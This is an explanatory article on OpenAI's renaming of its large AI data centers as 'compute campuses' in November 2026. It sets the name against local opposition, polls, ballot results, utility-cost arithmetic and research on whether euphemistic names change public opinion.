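# OpenAI's proposal to call its AI data centers "compute campuses"

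## Why OpenAI needs large sites and why many voters oppose them

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, calls its large AI data center sites "compute campuses." It adopted the name in the first week of November 2026, the same week that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A data center is one or more buildings full of servers, with the equipment to power and cool them. American cities have had ordinary data centers for decades, but the sites that OpenAI uses or plans in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan, Ohio and Georgia are far bigger, and some will draw as much electricity as a large city. OpenAI needs to build a lot, much of it in places where many residents don't want it, and it introduced the new name along with a set of promises to those residents.

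### What an AI data center contains

The buildings hold tall racks of servers. Each server contains several AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Fast cables connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. The rest of the site powers and cools the servers. A substation steps down high-voltage power, backup supplies cover outages, and some sites have their own power plant. The chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which pumps, pipes and fans carry away.

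The chips in these data centers train models and run them. A large language model consists of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the chips run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat the process for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers like to put them close together, and one very large site is worth more to them than the same chips spread over many small ones. Producing an answer with a finished model takes far less computation than training, but the work is continuous because the chips have to run the model again for every word or part of a word in a reply, for hundreds of millions of users.

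Epoch AI (2026), a research group that follows construction from satellite images, put OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 0.6 gigawatts in March 2026, with four of eight buildings probably in operation. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the average use of 700,000 US homes by OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI estimated that the chips at Abilene then had the computing power of half a million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. That comes to about 1,200 watts for each H100's worth of computing, including cooling, which is about what a small electric heater uses when running continuously. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a site in that state will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028.

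Better engineering has not reduced total power use so far. In *Stargate Community* (2026), a statement of what it offers host towns, OpenAI reports that its models use power more efficiently each year but that demand has risen faster, because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper.

### Stargate

Stargate is OpenAI's program to build large AI data centers with partners. It began in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Its target was 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. By September 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had already passed 10 gigawatts.

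OpenAI met its 10-gigawatt compute goal by counting signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026). Bloomberg added that "Stargate" had by then become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans, which makes the total easier to reach. OpenAI had contracted 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, 2 of them from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

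In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. The project includes at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The first 800 megawatts of computing should start up in 2028, and construction should run through 2032. In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply a further 457 megawatts over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). If the Ohio campus comes on top of the contracts that OpenAI counted in April, the company's planned capacity is now roughly 20 gigawatts, twice its 2029 target.

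Much of that has not been built yet. Abilene, the most advanced Stargate site, had reached half of its projected 1.2 gigawatts when Epoch AI examined it. The Decoder reports that an expansion in Texas fell through and that OpenAI paused a British project over energy costs and dropped a Norwegian site. Such changes are routine for an investor but more awkward for a power company that has begun to build for a customer of this size.

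### How one large customer changes everyone else's bill

Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay a utility's bills. Part of each bill covers fuel, and much of the rest covers power plants, lines and substations, whose cost hardly changes with how much electricity customers use. The number a utility needs depends on peak demand, the most power its customers draw at once, typically on a hot afternoon or a very cold morning. A data center that runs at full power around the clock adds its whole load to that peak, unless it can cut back when the grid is short of power.

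Suppose, using invented figures, that a utility has 500,000 similar customers who together draw 1,000 megawatts at the peak. Its plants and lines cost $500 million a year, so each customer pays $1,000 a year for them. A new data center would add 500 megawatts, bringing the peak to 1,500. The utility divides its costs by share of peak demand, so the data center would pay a third of them. The effect on other customers' bills depends on how much the utility has to spend to serve the data center.

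| Situation | Added cost per year | Data center pays | Each existing customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility has spare plants and lines and builds little | $100 million | $200 million | $800 |
| The utility must build new plants and lines | $400 million | $300 million | $1,200 |
| It must build, and a contract charges the data center the full added cost | $400 million | $400 million | $1,000 |
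| It builds, the project is canceled, and nobody has guaranteed the cost | $400 million | nothing | $1,800 |

If the data center adds less than $250 million in costs, it helps pay for the existing system and everyone else's share falls. Above that amount, existing customers subsidize the data center, even though it pays the same price per megawatt as they do.

The contract in the third row is a large-load agreement, which is a contract or special rate under which a utility serves a very large customer. These agreements often include financial assurance, meaning collateral or a guarantee that covers the utility's spending if a project is delayed, reduced or canceled. This protects other customers from the outcome in the last row. The example leaves out fuel and the wholesale price of power, which can rise for everybody when demand grows faster than supply.

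OpenAI describes arrangements of both favorable kinds. In Wisconsin, it says, the developers underwrite all the investment in power infrastructure through a dedicated rate from the utility WEC Energy. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy plans to serve the site mostly from existing plants and a new battery that the project pays for, and the site would contribute to the grid's fixed costs. OpenAI is describing how the arrangements are designed to work, and the Wisconsin rate was still a proposal when it wrote. Whether other customers end up paying more depends on what the utilities eventually spend and how state regulators divide the costs.

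### What residents object to

The objection involving the most money is that data centers could raise electricity bills. The scale of their demand makes the worry reasonable. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* cites a Department of Energy report in which data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Deutscher reports that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines for the Ohio campus. If ordinary ratepayers covered costs like these, the effect would be many times that in the second row of the table. If the developer and its tenant pay, neighbors' bills may not change, and could even fall where the grid has spare capacity. The argument in any given county is therefore about the terms of a contract, which residents often cannot read.

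Newer cooling systems can use much less water. Traditional cooling evaporates some of its water to carry off heat, so the operator must keep adding more. A closed-loop system recirculates the same coolant, usually water mixed with propylene glycol, between the chips and outdoor pipes cooled by fans. OpenAI states that all its Stargate campuses use closed-loop or similar low-water designs. It quotes the mayor of Abilene, Weldon Hurt, as saying that the site there uses half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. If that is right, the common belief that data centers drain town reservoirs does not fit the newer sites. However, published meter readings would be better evidence than a mayor's figure quoted by the company. The figure also covers only on-site cooling, not any water that power plants use to supply the electricity.

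Noise comes from the fans and, where a site makes its own power, from the engines. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's … Gas Power Plant* that the permit for the plant at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, allows 620 gas engines. How much noise reaches a neighbor depends on distance, walls and equipment, so a measurement at one site is a poor guide to the noise at another. OpenAI has promised to commission independent noise studies.

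Land has become a bigger issue as developers look beyond cities. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while most new ones are planned for rural areas, where industrial buildings would replace fields and open views. Some projects would reuse damaged land instead. The Ohio campus stands on an old nuclear site, and in Janesville, Wisconsin, a developer wanted a former General Motors plant that has stood empty for nearly two decades. Janesville's residents still resisted, so the loss of farmland cannot fully explain the opposition.

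Critics draw most of their case from OpenAI's own job figures. The company expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term ones. That is 14 construction jobs for each long-term one, and about one long-term job for every 4 megawatts. A campus that uses as much power as some seven million homes would employ about as many people as a large hospital. OpenAI says that regularly replacing the hardware will keep skilled workers and local suppliers busy. This is plausible because chips age quickly, but it is a forecast, and the suppliers may not be local. For a poor rural county, 2,500 steady jobs may still be more than any other employer is offering.

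People who object to tax breaks for data centers often object to secrecy as well. States and towns compete for the sites with tax incentives, and residents ask why some of the world's richest companies need them. Supporters answer that a site can bring in revenue even with a tax break. In Boulder City, Nevada, they argued that the city would need new income as its leases to solar farms ran out. Either side can be right, depending on how much tax a town gives up and how much the site still pays.

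Secrecy makes that hard to check. Developers have asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which bar them from discussing a proposed project, so residents may not hear of it until the main decisions have been made. Companies do have reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and the site's physical security. Still, secrecy is the complaint opponents make most angrily. *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026) quotes Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for openness about data centers, as saying that "anger out of being shut out" had helped the November measures to pass. In Wrightstown, a Wisconsin village, 87% of voters said in an August advisory vote that they did not support data centers, after learning that local leaders had held preliminary talks with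 a developer.

### What the polls measured

Three large polls in 2026 found opposition, and their wording differs enough to matter.

In Gallup interviews from March 2 to 18, 71% of US adults opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

Between July 20 and August 9, the Pew Research Center asked 10,548 adults about data centers in general, without mentioning AI in the label, and about particular effects. It found that 54% of Americans consider data centers "mostly bad" for the environment. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that the share had been 39% in January.

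| Share of US adults who call data centers "mostly bad" for… | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Negative views rose most on quality of life nearby, by 19 points in about half a year. Only 4% thought data centers mostly good for the environment, for energy costs or for life in the neighborhood. But critics remain a minority on jobs and taxes, which suggests that the economic case for a site could still persuade people. Kennedy also found many people who were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them, and their reaction to OpenAI's proposed term is the most important to watch.

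The third poll, by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute, covered 3,424 adults from July 7 to 24, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that 53% were extremely or very concerned about the environmental impacts of AI as a whole, up from 41% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 38% to 60%. Democrats account for much of the overall increase, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders. Yet about half of respondents expected data centers to benefit technology and job creation at least somewhat. Majorities in both parties wanted data centers to pay for grid upgrades and use clean energy, and wanted a cap on the number of new facilities.

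A person can hope for the jobs, want the company to pay for the grid, and still tell Gallup that the data center should go somewhere else, so their view is hard to reduce to a yes or no.

### The votes of November 3, 2026

On November 3, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. All but one of the results went against development, according to a count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, which Fortune reported in *OpenAI turns on the charm after voters turned on data centers* (Sataua, 2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks down the count. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have allowed or endorsed development. The exception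 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments, including data centers.

Ohio supplied 21 of the 41 measures, and four of those were separate rezoning questions in the town of Wilmington. Nine measures were non-binding. The places were also not a representative sample of the country, since a question usually reaches the ballot where somebody has proposed a data center or a group has organized against one. Even so, 40 of 41 is a remarkable result given how much the wording varied, with some questions requiring a yes to stop development and others a no.

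Boulder City's Question 1 put the issue to voters most directly. It asked whether to allow data centers on roughly 14,000 acres of city-owned land in the Eldorado Valley, where the city already leases land for solar farms, batteries and a gas plant. Opponents raised concerns about water and power. According to *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026), nearly 71% voted no, in a town where registered Republicans outnumber Democrats by more than two to one. Voters already knew the issue from months of argument over a different data center on federal land inside the city limits.

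Janesville's measure requires the city to hold a referendum on any development plan above $450 million at the former General Motors site, where a data center proposal had already failed. It won 62.82% of the vote in unofficial results. Business groups had campaigned against it, arguing that cleaning up the site will already cost $30 million and that a compulsory vote will scare off all kinds of investors, including factory owners. That is a serious objection to the method, but it applies much less to a rule aimed only at data centers. In April, about two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle is building a campus that OpenAI will use, had backed a similar measure giving residents more say over development incentives.

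The widest margins came in advisory votes in Illinois. In Joliet, nearly 80% voted no when asked whether the city council should approve the construction of data centers to power artificial intelligence. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that 83.27% of voters in Chouteau Township, near St. Louis, voted against support for data center development. Lopsided results may be more likely when a vote isn't binding.

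So far, the same anger seems mostly not to have decided who won office. In national exit polling, more than half of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in choosing a candidate for Congress, but the Associated Press found that the cost of living mattered more to them. In Boulder City, a mayor who had been open to a data center won re-election with about 77% of the vote, and the council candidate who had campaigned on opposition came third in a race for two seats. In Conneaut, Ohio, about two-thirds of voters backed a local halt on data centers while splitting between the two candidates for governor. Heath quotes the political scientist David Damore, who had seen no evidence that data centers drove turnout in Nevada and thought that the voters who cared most about them already leaned Democratic. Local officials can apparently be friendly to the industry and stay in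 office, but projects that have to win a local vote of their own have a much poorer record.

### The promised freeze in Texas

A candidate's position could matter most to OpenAI in Texas. The state has more operating data centers than any other except Virginia, and about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to be built there, according to figures collected in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). OpenAI has sites in Abilene, Shackelford County and Milam County.

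Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, promised in her campaign an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the state legislature passes "real protections" for Texans. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt to new permits or construction. She first called for one in July, complaining that data centers were "guzzling up all our water" and electricity while residents had no say. The laws she wants include a requirement to hire skilled, licensed union labor and a ban on NDAs. *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes the freeze as lasting until the legislature meets in January to write such laws. But Hinojosa takes office on January 19, so a freeze would have to run while lawmakers debate.

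Its reach has already shrunk. Thomas reported in the newsletter of Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, that she said in a television interview on November 19 that she has no power to stop data centers that hold their permits. That same week, Texas had resumed approving gas plants for data centers after a two-month pause, with about 5 gigawatts approved in a few days. One of the permits went to the 620-engine plant, which will supply up to 2,582 megawatts to the Shackelford County campus that the developer Vantage is building for OpenAI. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Thomas estimates that the state could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts before the new governor is sworn in.

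## How OpenAI proposed the name "compute campuses"

OpenAI began preparing its response to this opposition in August. The public first heard of the new name on Sunday, November 1, two days before the midterms, when *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, reported that the company would start a "policy and PR blitz" right after the election (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The blitz would include an effort to rebrand data centers as "AI compute campuses." "Compute" is the industry's noun for computing power.

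The two columnists had spoken to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. His team had spent about three months collecting policy proposals, some new and some repackaged. The columnists listed the name "compute campuses" among the company's plans for data centers, along with agreements with host communities and proposals for state laws, and called it an "intentionally provocative rebranding effort." OpenAI would argue that its sites differ from "legacy data centers" and can transform local economies, and it pointed to the project in Pike County, Ohio.

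### The rest of the week

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the name to Business Insider, saying that the new term "better describes the scale and role of the infrastructure we're building for AI." TechSpot's *OpenAI's plan to make data centers less hated* (2026) quoted the statement on Monday, November 2.

That same Monday, OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program, under which its future sites would cut their power use when the grid is short of power. Geman (2026) reported the news that morning in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*, using an advance copy of the announcement. The published version, OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, describes a national program for "our future compute campuses." Politico also published a long memo by Lehane about the 2028 presidential election that Monday.

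On Tuesday, voters sided against data centers in all but one of the 41 local measures. On Thursday, November 5, OpenAI released its National Community Compact, a list of promises to the towns where it builds, and the "Compute Campus Policy Blueprint," a set of proposals for lawmakers. OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced both. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that day that the company had to "listen and respond with concrete action." He also acknowledged that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and communities losing control over their futures. The next day, Sataua reported on the name and the promises for Fortune and asked two outside strategists about the name, which neither expected to help much.

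### Who uses the name

Many headlines made the renaming sound less settled than it was. TechCrunch reported on November 1 that OpenAI "might" rebrand its data centers, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Might Rebrand Its Data Centers As 'AI Compute Campuses'* (2026) repeated this the following afternoon. Tom's Hardware ran the headline *OpenAI considers rebranding data centers to 'AI compute campuses'*, and the summary line of Hale's *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (2026) said the company "could" do so. OpenAI had already adopted the name by then. About four hours before Hale's article appeared, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026) quoted the company as saying that families and small businesses should not have to "subsidize a compute campus's electricity needs."

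The caution made more sense for the other half of the plan. OpenAI can call its own sites whatever it likes, but VandeHei and Allen described an argument about what everybody should call them, and the company can only try to persuade reporters, utilities and county boards to go along. A government has more power over names. President Trump signed an executive order in September that renamed artificial intelligence "superintelligence," and TechSpot notes that the Department of Justice soon used the term in a statement about a fraud case.

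OpenAI still uses the term "data center." In its Grid Protectors announcement, it wrote that "U.S. data center capacity" should exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030, and Lehane referred in his LinkedIn post to voters' concerns about "data centers." At least in these examples, OpenAI uses the old term for the industry and for what voters dislike, and the new one for what it intends to build. The distinction is convenient for the company, since the national total presumably includes its own sites.

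News outlets mostly kept "data center" that week. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*, both used it in their headlines. Combs (2026), in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*, reported the new term as part of the news, noting in the summary that the company now used it. Sataua put the term in quotation marks and described the sites as "loud, dull, gray buildings." EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) came closest to adopting the term, using the slightly plainer "computing campuses" without quotation marks.

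Reporters' use of the old name is weak evidence about whether the new one will last, because they need it to explain the renaming to readers. Use of the new name by utilities, construction partners and local officials would be better evidence, because residents learn about these projects from hearing notices and rate filings. When Georgia Power (2026) announced in July that it would serve OpenAI's site in Effingham County, it called the site a "project."

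### What was new in November

Both OpenAI and journalists had already used the word "campus" for AI data centers. In its January 2026 statement to host towns, OpenAI wrote of "Stargate campuses" and "AI campuses" throughout. It also contrasted them with "traditional datacenters," which it said use far more water, so the comparison with "legacy data centers" was at least nine months old when Axios reported it. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI's "Stargate Project data center mega-campuses" a year before the renaming, and Geman wrote of "data center campuses" on the day OpenAI switched to its new term.

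OpenAI had itself been using the old name. In April 2026 it said it was evaluating "potential data center locations" across the country. In August, when it joined the Ohio project, it warned that "the full data center will not be built all at once."

The change in November was smaller than the headlines suggested. OpenAI replaced "AI," "Stargate" or "data center" with "compute," adopted one label for all such sites, and began arguing that the label marks a real difference. VandeHei and Allen had reported the phrase as "AI compute campuses," but the spokesperson and OpenAI's own announcements omitted "AI." Whatever the reason, the shorter name mentions neither data centers nor AI, and polls in 2026 had found growing unease about the environmental effects of each.

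### The case for a separate name

The spokesperson's point about "scale" is the half of OpenAI's case that is easier to accept. "Data center" can mean a single building that serves local banks and hospitals, or a site like Abilene, which already draws about 600 megawatts. A county board that has approved the first kind may badly misjudge the second, so a separate term for the largest sites could help people understand what a developer is proposing. But "compute campus" does not convey size very well, because someone who has never heard the phrase would have no reason to think of a power plant with 620 gas engines. "Gigawatt data center" would be more informative, though uglier.

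The "role" half concerns the local economy. The spokesperson described the sites as "long-term investments in computing, energy infrastructure and skilled work," and said that OpenAI wants host communities to help shape them and share in the opportunities. According to Sataua's account of the blueprint, the owner has to upgrade the specialized equipment repeatedly, which could sustain demand for skilled workers and local suppliers long after construction ends.

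This argument has some merit. Replacing the chips at a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips may cost more than its walls and roofs did, and workers have to install the new ones. But ordinary data centers replace their servers too, so the argument supports a separate name only if upgrades at AI sites employ many more local people. Much of the money would go to chip makers, most of them outside Pike County.

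VandeHei and Allen's account suggests a more political purpose. They present the name as part of OpenAI's attempt to stem a bipartisan backlash, and a company that only wanted a more accurate technical term would not need an "intentionally provocative" one. OpenAI may sincerely think its sites deserve a different word and also hope the word will arouse less anger.

### Lehane's campaign

The name was a small part of Lehane's plan. The first proposal VandeHei and Allen listed was for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful AI systems. Lehane calls these safeguards "speed limits," another familiar, reassuring phrase for something many voters know little about. Other proposals covered education and support for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and American leadership in setting global standards. OpenAI wanted to start during the lame-duck session of Congress, between the election and the arrival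 of new members in January, and to reach politicians about to start running for president.

Some of this repeated positions from a policy agenda that OpenAI had published by June. In it, OpenAI asked Congress to have the most capable models evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main body for the safety of advanced AI. Once a comprehensive federal framework exists, OpenAI would support preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

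On data centers, by contrast, the company wants states to pass laws. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, since states already regulate utilities, but OpenAI's choice of where to seek rules has attracted attention. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) discusses Lehane's description of the state-by-state route as "reverse federalism" alongside a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums. OpenAI's president helps fund the super PAC, which is trying to preempt state AI laws.

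Lehane made the electoral argument in "2028: The AI Election," the memo that Politico published. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes it. Lehane compares 2028 with 1932, when Franklin D. Roosevelt won the presidency during the Depression and then created the New Deal. He thinks a candidate could win similar authority with a "third path" between people who want AI to advance without speed limits and people who would leave control of it to "a self-appointed elite." He asks candidates to answer five questions about safety and human control, taxes, children and jobs, affordability, and the race with China.

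The memo's warning about data centers drew the most notice. By early October, Lehane writes, one in five ads from Democratic candidates or groups mentioned them. Most of the critical ads that month ran in a few states where companies are planning or building sites, mainly Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. He imagines an event early in the 2028 Democratic race where candidates have to raise their hands if they support a moratorium. In his scenario, the United States loses its lead in AI to China six months later because it lacks computing power. He likens backing a moratorium to voting for war in Iraq in 2002.

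Many Democrats in Congress voted to authorize that war when it seemed politically safe, and some of them were hurt by that vote in later primaries. Lehane is telling candidates that an easy pledge can become a liability. That is a reasonable point about political risk, but in making the comparison he assumes what he needs to prove. A show of hands in a primary doesn't stop any construction, so it could not cause a shortage six months later. Candidates would suffer only if a shortage did occur and voters blamed people who had favored a pause. A candidate who defends data centers also takes a risk, because voters could get angry if electricity bills rise. Lehane's employer needs the sites, which is a good reason to ask for independent evidence that a pause would make the country lose its lead.

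According to the memo, OpenAI's analysts also found likely Chinese Communist Party influence operations that spread claims about AI construction raising household electricity bills. Whether the claim is true in a particular county doesn't depend on who spreads it, though a hostile government may well want to slow American construction. TechSpot similarly objects to supporters who blame Chinese campaigns for the opposition, saying that the campaigns use accurate information.

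Lehane's polling is more favorable to OpenAI than the surveys of neighbors. The memo reports that 66% of voters support continued AI development, including 53% who want stronger safeguards, while 24% prefer a pause. Voters also prefer, by 25 points, a candidate who leads their party on AI policy to one who follows it. People can support AI without wanting a data center nearby, so these figures are consistent with Gallup's. They also help explain why OpenAI might want a new name. A politician who wants to take Lehane's middle position may find it easier to demand good terms for "compute campuses" than to defend data centers.

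### Whether the promises came before the vote

OpenAI says it was working on its pledges before Americans voted against data centers, as Moon reported on November 5. The evidence supports this. In January the company committed to paying its own way on energy, preparing a local plan for every Stargate site, and working with utilities on ways to reduce power use when the grid is under stress. Georgia Power announced the arrangement to cut up to 1,000 megawatts in Effingham County on July 22, more than three months before the election. In August OpenAI said it was meeting with residents and local groups to shape an "Ohio Community Compact." VandeHei and Allen described the coming compacts two days before the results were known.

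Lehane's LinkedIn post gave a somewhat different impression because it talked about listening to what voters had said that week. OpenAI could not have drawn up the whole program in two days, and it had intended to publish after the election in any case. But opposition had been visible since the spring, in Gallup's poll and the Port Washington vote, so the company may well have been responding to public anger that predated the November 3 election. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the results changed any of the wording.

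### The objections of Adamson and Steinhauser

Allen Adamson, a veteran brand strategist, told Sataua that "you can't rename your way out of a problem." He compared the new name with Facebook's change to Meta, after which the company still ran social media. He also said that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse," so residents might expect a place where people research AI but get one that houses servers and power equipment.

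That is a little unfair to the word "campus." Hospitals and factories have campuses too, and the press used the word for data centers before OpenAI adopted the new phrase. But the press usually put "data center" next to it, which makes the kind of campus much clearer to most people than "compute" does.

Adamson also said that rebranding works best after the product has improved, because people then have a reason to look again. OpenAI released its promises in the same week as the name, but nobody can see the improvements yet. The Compact covers future sites that OpenAI will own and operate, and the Effingham County campus is still being planned. By Adamson's test, OpenAI chose the name too early, and it might have done better to wait until at least one town could report that the fans were quiet and bills were stable.

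Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and is trying to win his party over to AI safeguards, expects the term to confuse residents at first but change little once they understand what a developer is building. They would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that uses a lot of water and raises their power bills, he told Sataua. The initial confusion could hurt OpenAI, because residents who overlook a notice about a "compute campus" and later learn that it meant a data center would have another reason to feel shut out. Secrecy already angers opponents more than almost anything else.

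Steinhauser's description includes some things a company can change and one, the building's size, that it mostly can't. Closed-loop cooling can keep water use low, and a well-written contract can protect other customers' bills. If OpenAI keeps its promises, residents may eventually have less to object to, but little of that will be because of the name. Even good terms may not be enough. TechSpot mentions a Pennsylvania developer whose offer of a $10,000 "grant" failed to win people over.

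An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune by email that the company wants the sites to bring lasting jobs and growth to the surrounding area, and wants residents to help decide how it builds them. The spokesperson stated the company's goals but didn't answer Adamson's point about choosing a name that describes the place as it is.

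## Evidence from earlier renamings on whether a new name changes opinion

Researchers have tested renamings by giving randomly chosen groups of people different names for the same thing, and their results are somewhat more encouraging for OpenAI than the views of the two strategists who spoke to Sataua. A milder name often increases the share of favorable answers, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, and part of the difference remains even when people know what the name refers to. But several experiments found no effect for topics people had already heard a lot about, and nobody appears to have published a test of "compute campus".

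### Milder words for unpleasant things

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 2021, reports four studies of how 1,906 US residents reacted to the same act under an agreeable or a disagreeable name. Some participants read about "Emily working at a meat processing plant," while others read that she worked at a slaughterhouse, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*. People rated the acts more favorably under the milder terms. They also regarded both versions as largely true and trusted speakers who used either one much more than they trusted liars.

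The Emily example is close to OpenAI's situation, since both names for her workplace are accurate and one is much easier to like. In the fourth study, the researchers gave some participants the facts behind the description, which reduced the effect of word choice but did not eliminate it. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, also concluded from eight experiments with 4,828 people that wording persuades most when details are missing.

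Other studies have found that wording still affects opinion after people learn the facts. Ohio University's *Language matters when discussing support of interrogation techniques* (2019) reports five experiments in which both liberals and conservatives reacted worse to "torture" than to "enhanced interrogation," even when they read identical descriptions of the methods. The researchers ran three of the experiments in the weeks after a long Senate report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners, when information was easy to find. In *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2025), 3,081 people judged cases of bribery and fraud. Euphemisms made the offenses seem less serious and made people less inclined to punish them. Spelling out the plain meaning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

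Euphemisms can help companies too. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, an experiment with six business scenarios, found that when a company described its practices in euphemisms, people judged unethical ones less harshly and ethical ones more favorably. Not every euphemism works, however. *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism* found that this familiar phrase does not.

These experiments show that a name can change a judgment even when nobody is lying. They are weaker evidence of how a name would affect the neighbors of a data center. Walker pointed out that his participants were judging fictional people and did not know who had chosen the words or what that person stood to gain. Residents of Pike County, Ohio, do know who wants to build the campus there.

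### Names for treated wastewater

Studies of recycled sewage more closely resemble a local dispute, because the public has blocked several projects that would have put it into drinking water. In *What's in a name*, Menegaki, Mellon and colleagues (2009) surveyed farmers about irrigating with water from treatment plants, and consumers about buying the produce. Some respondents read about "recycled water" and others read about the same water under the name "treated wastewater." Both farmers and consumers were more willing to use it when it was called "recycled water."

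The name changed what consumers would pay but not what farmers would. The researchers suggest that disgust matters more when people choose their own food than when they make a business decision about what others will eat. If so, a new name might sway a county board negotiating a contract less than it sways a resident reading a headline, but this is a guess, since board members also answer to voters.

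In *What's in a name?*, Ellis, Savchenko and Messer tested 21 names for drinkable recycled water. They first asked 305 adults at a farmers' market and a shopping mall in Delaware to rate six randomly chosen names from 1 to 5. Then they asked 907 visitors at a university event to rate the six names that had scored best. "Pure," "Eco-Friendly" and "Advanced Purified" scored highest. The industry's usual terms, including "Reclaimed," "Reused" and "Recycled," scored poorly. "Recycled" had scored better than "treated wastewater" in the earlier study, so a new name can be more popular than the one it replaces and still score poorly against other options.

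Half of the 907 visitors were offered a cup of the water before rating the names, and 355 of those 453 people drank it. The differences between the ratings grew with this experience, although one might expect it to make the names matter less. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to rename something, but participants were rating names, not deciding whether their town should build a plant. Those who drank the water also had a harmless experience that fitted a name like "Pure," whereas a neighbor's first experience of a data center may be two years of construction traffic.

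### "Fracking" and "natural gas"

Fracking is a better comparison because it is an industrial activity that brings a region money and disturbs the people living near it. The technique frees gas from rock by injecting water, sand and chemicals at high pressure. In *Public opinion on energy development*, Clarke, Hart and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 Americans about it, calling it either "fracking" or "shale oil or gas development." People supported it more under the longer name, whatever their politics. They associated "fracking" with negative thoughts and impacts and the longer name with positive ones, and the researchers found that these associations partly explained the difference in support.

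Kromer, Goidel and Climek (2017), in *Does It Really Make a Fracking Difference?*, ran a similar comparison in telephone polls in Louisiana and Maryland. Interviewers described hydraulic fracturing to everyone but used the word "fracking" with only half of them. In Louisiana, using the word cut the share who wanted the state to encourage drilling by 13 points in both 2012 and 2013. In 2012, the share who answered "don't know" rose by the same 13 points, from 13% to 26%, so the word made supporters unsure rather than opposed. It did not significantly change how safe people in either state thought the process was.

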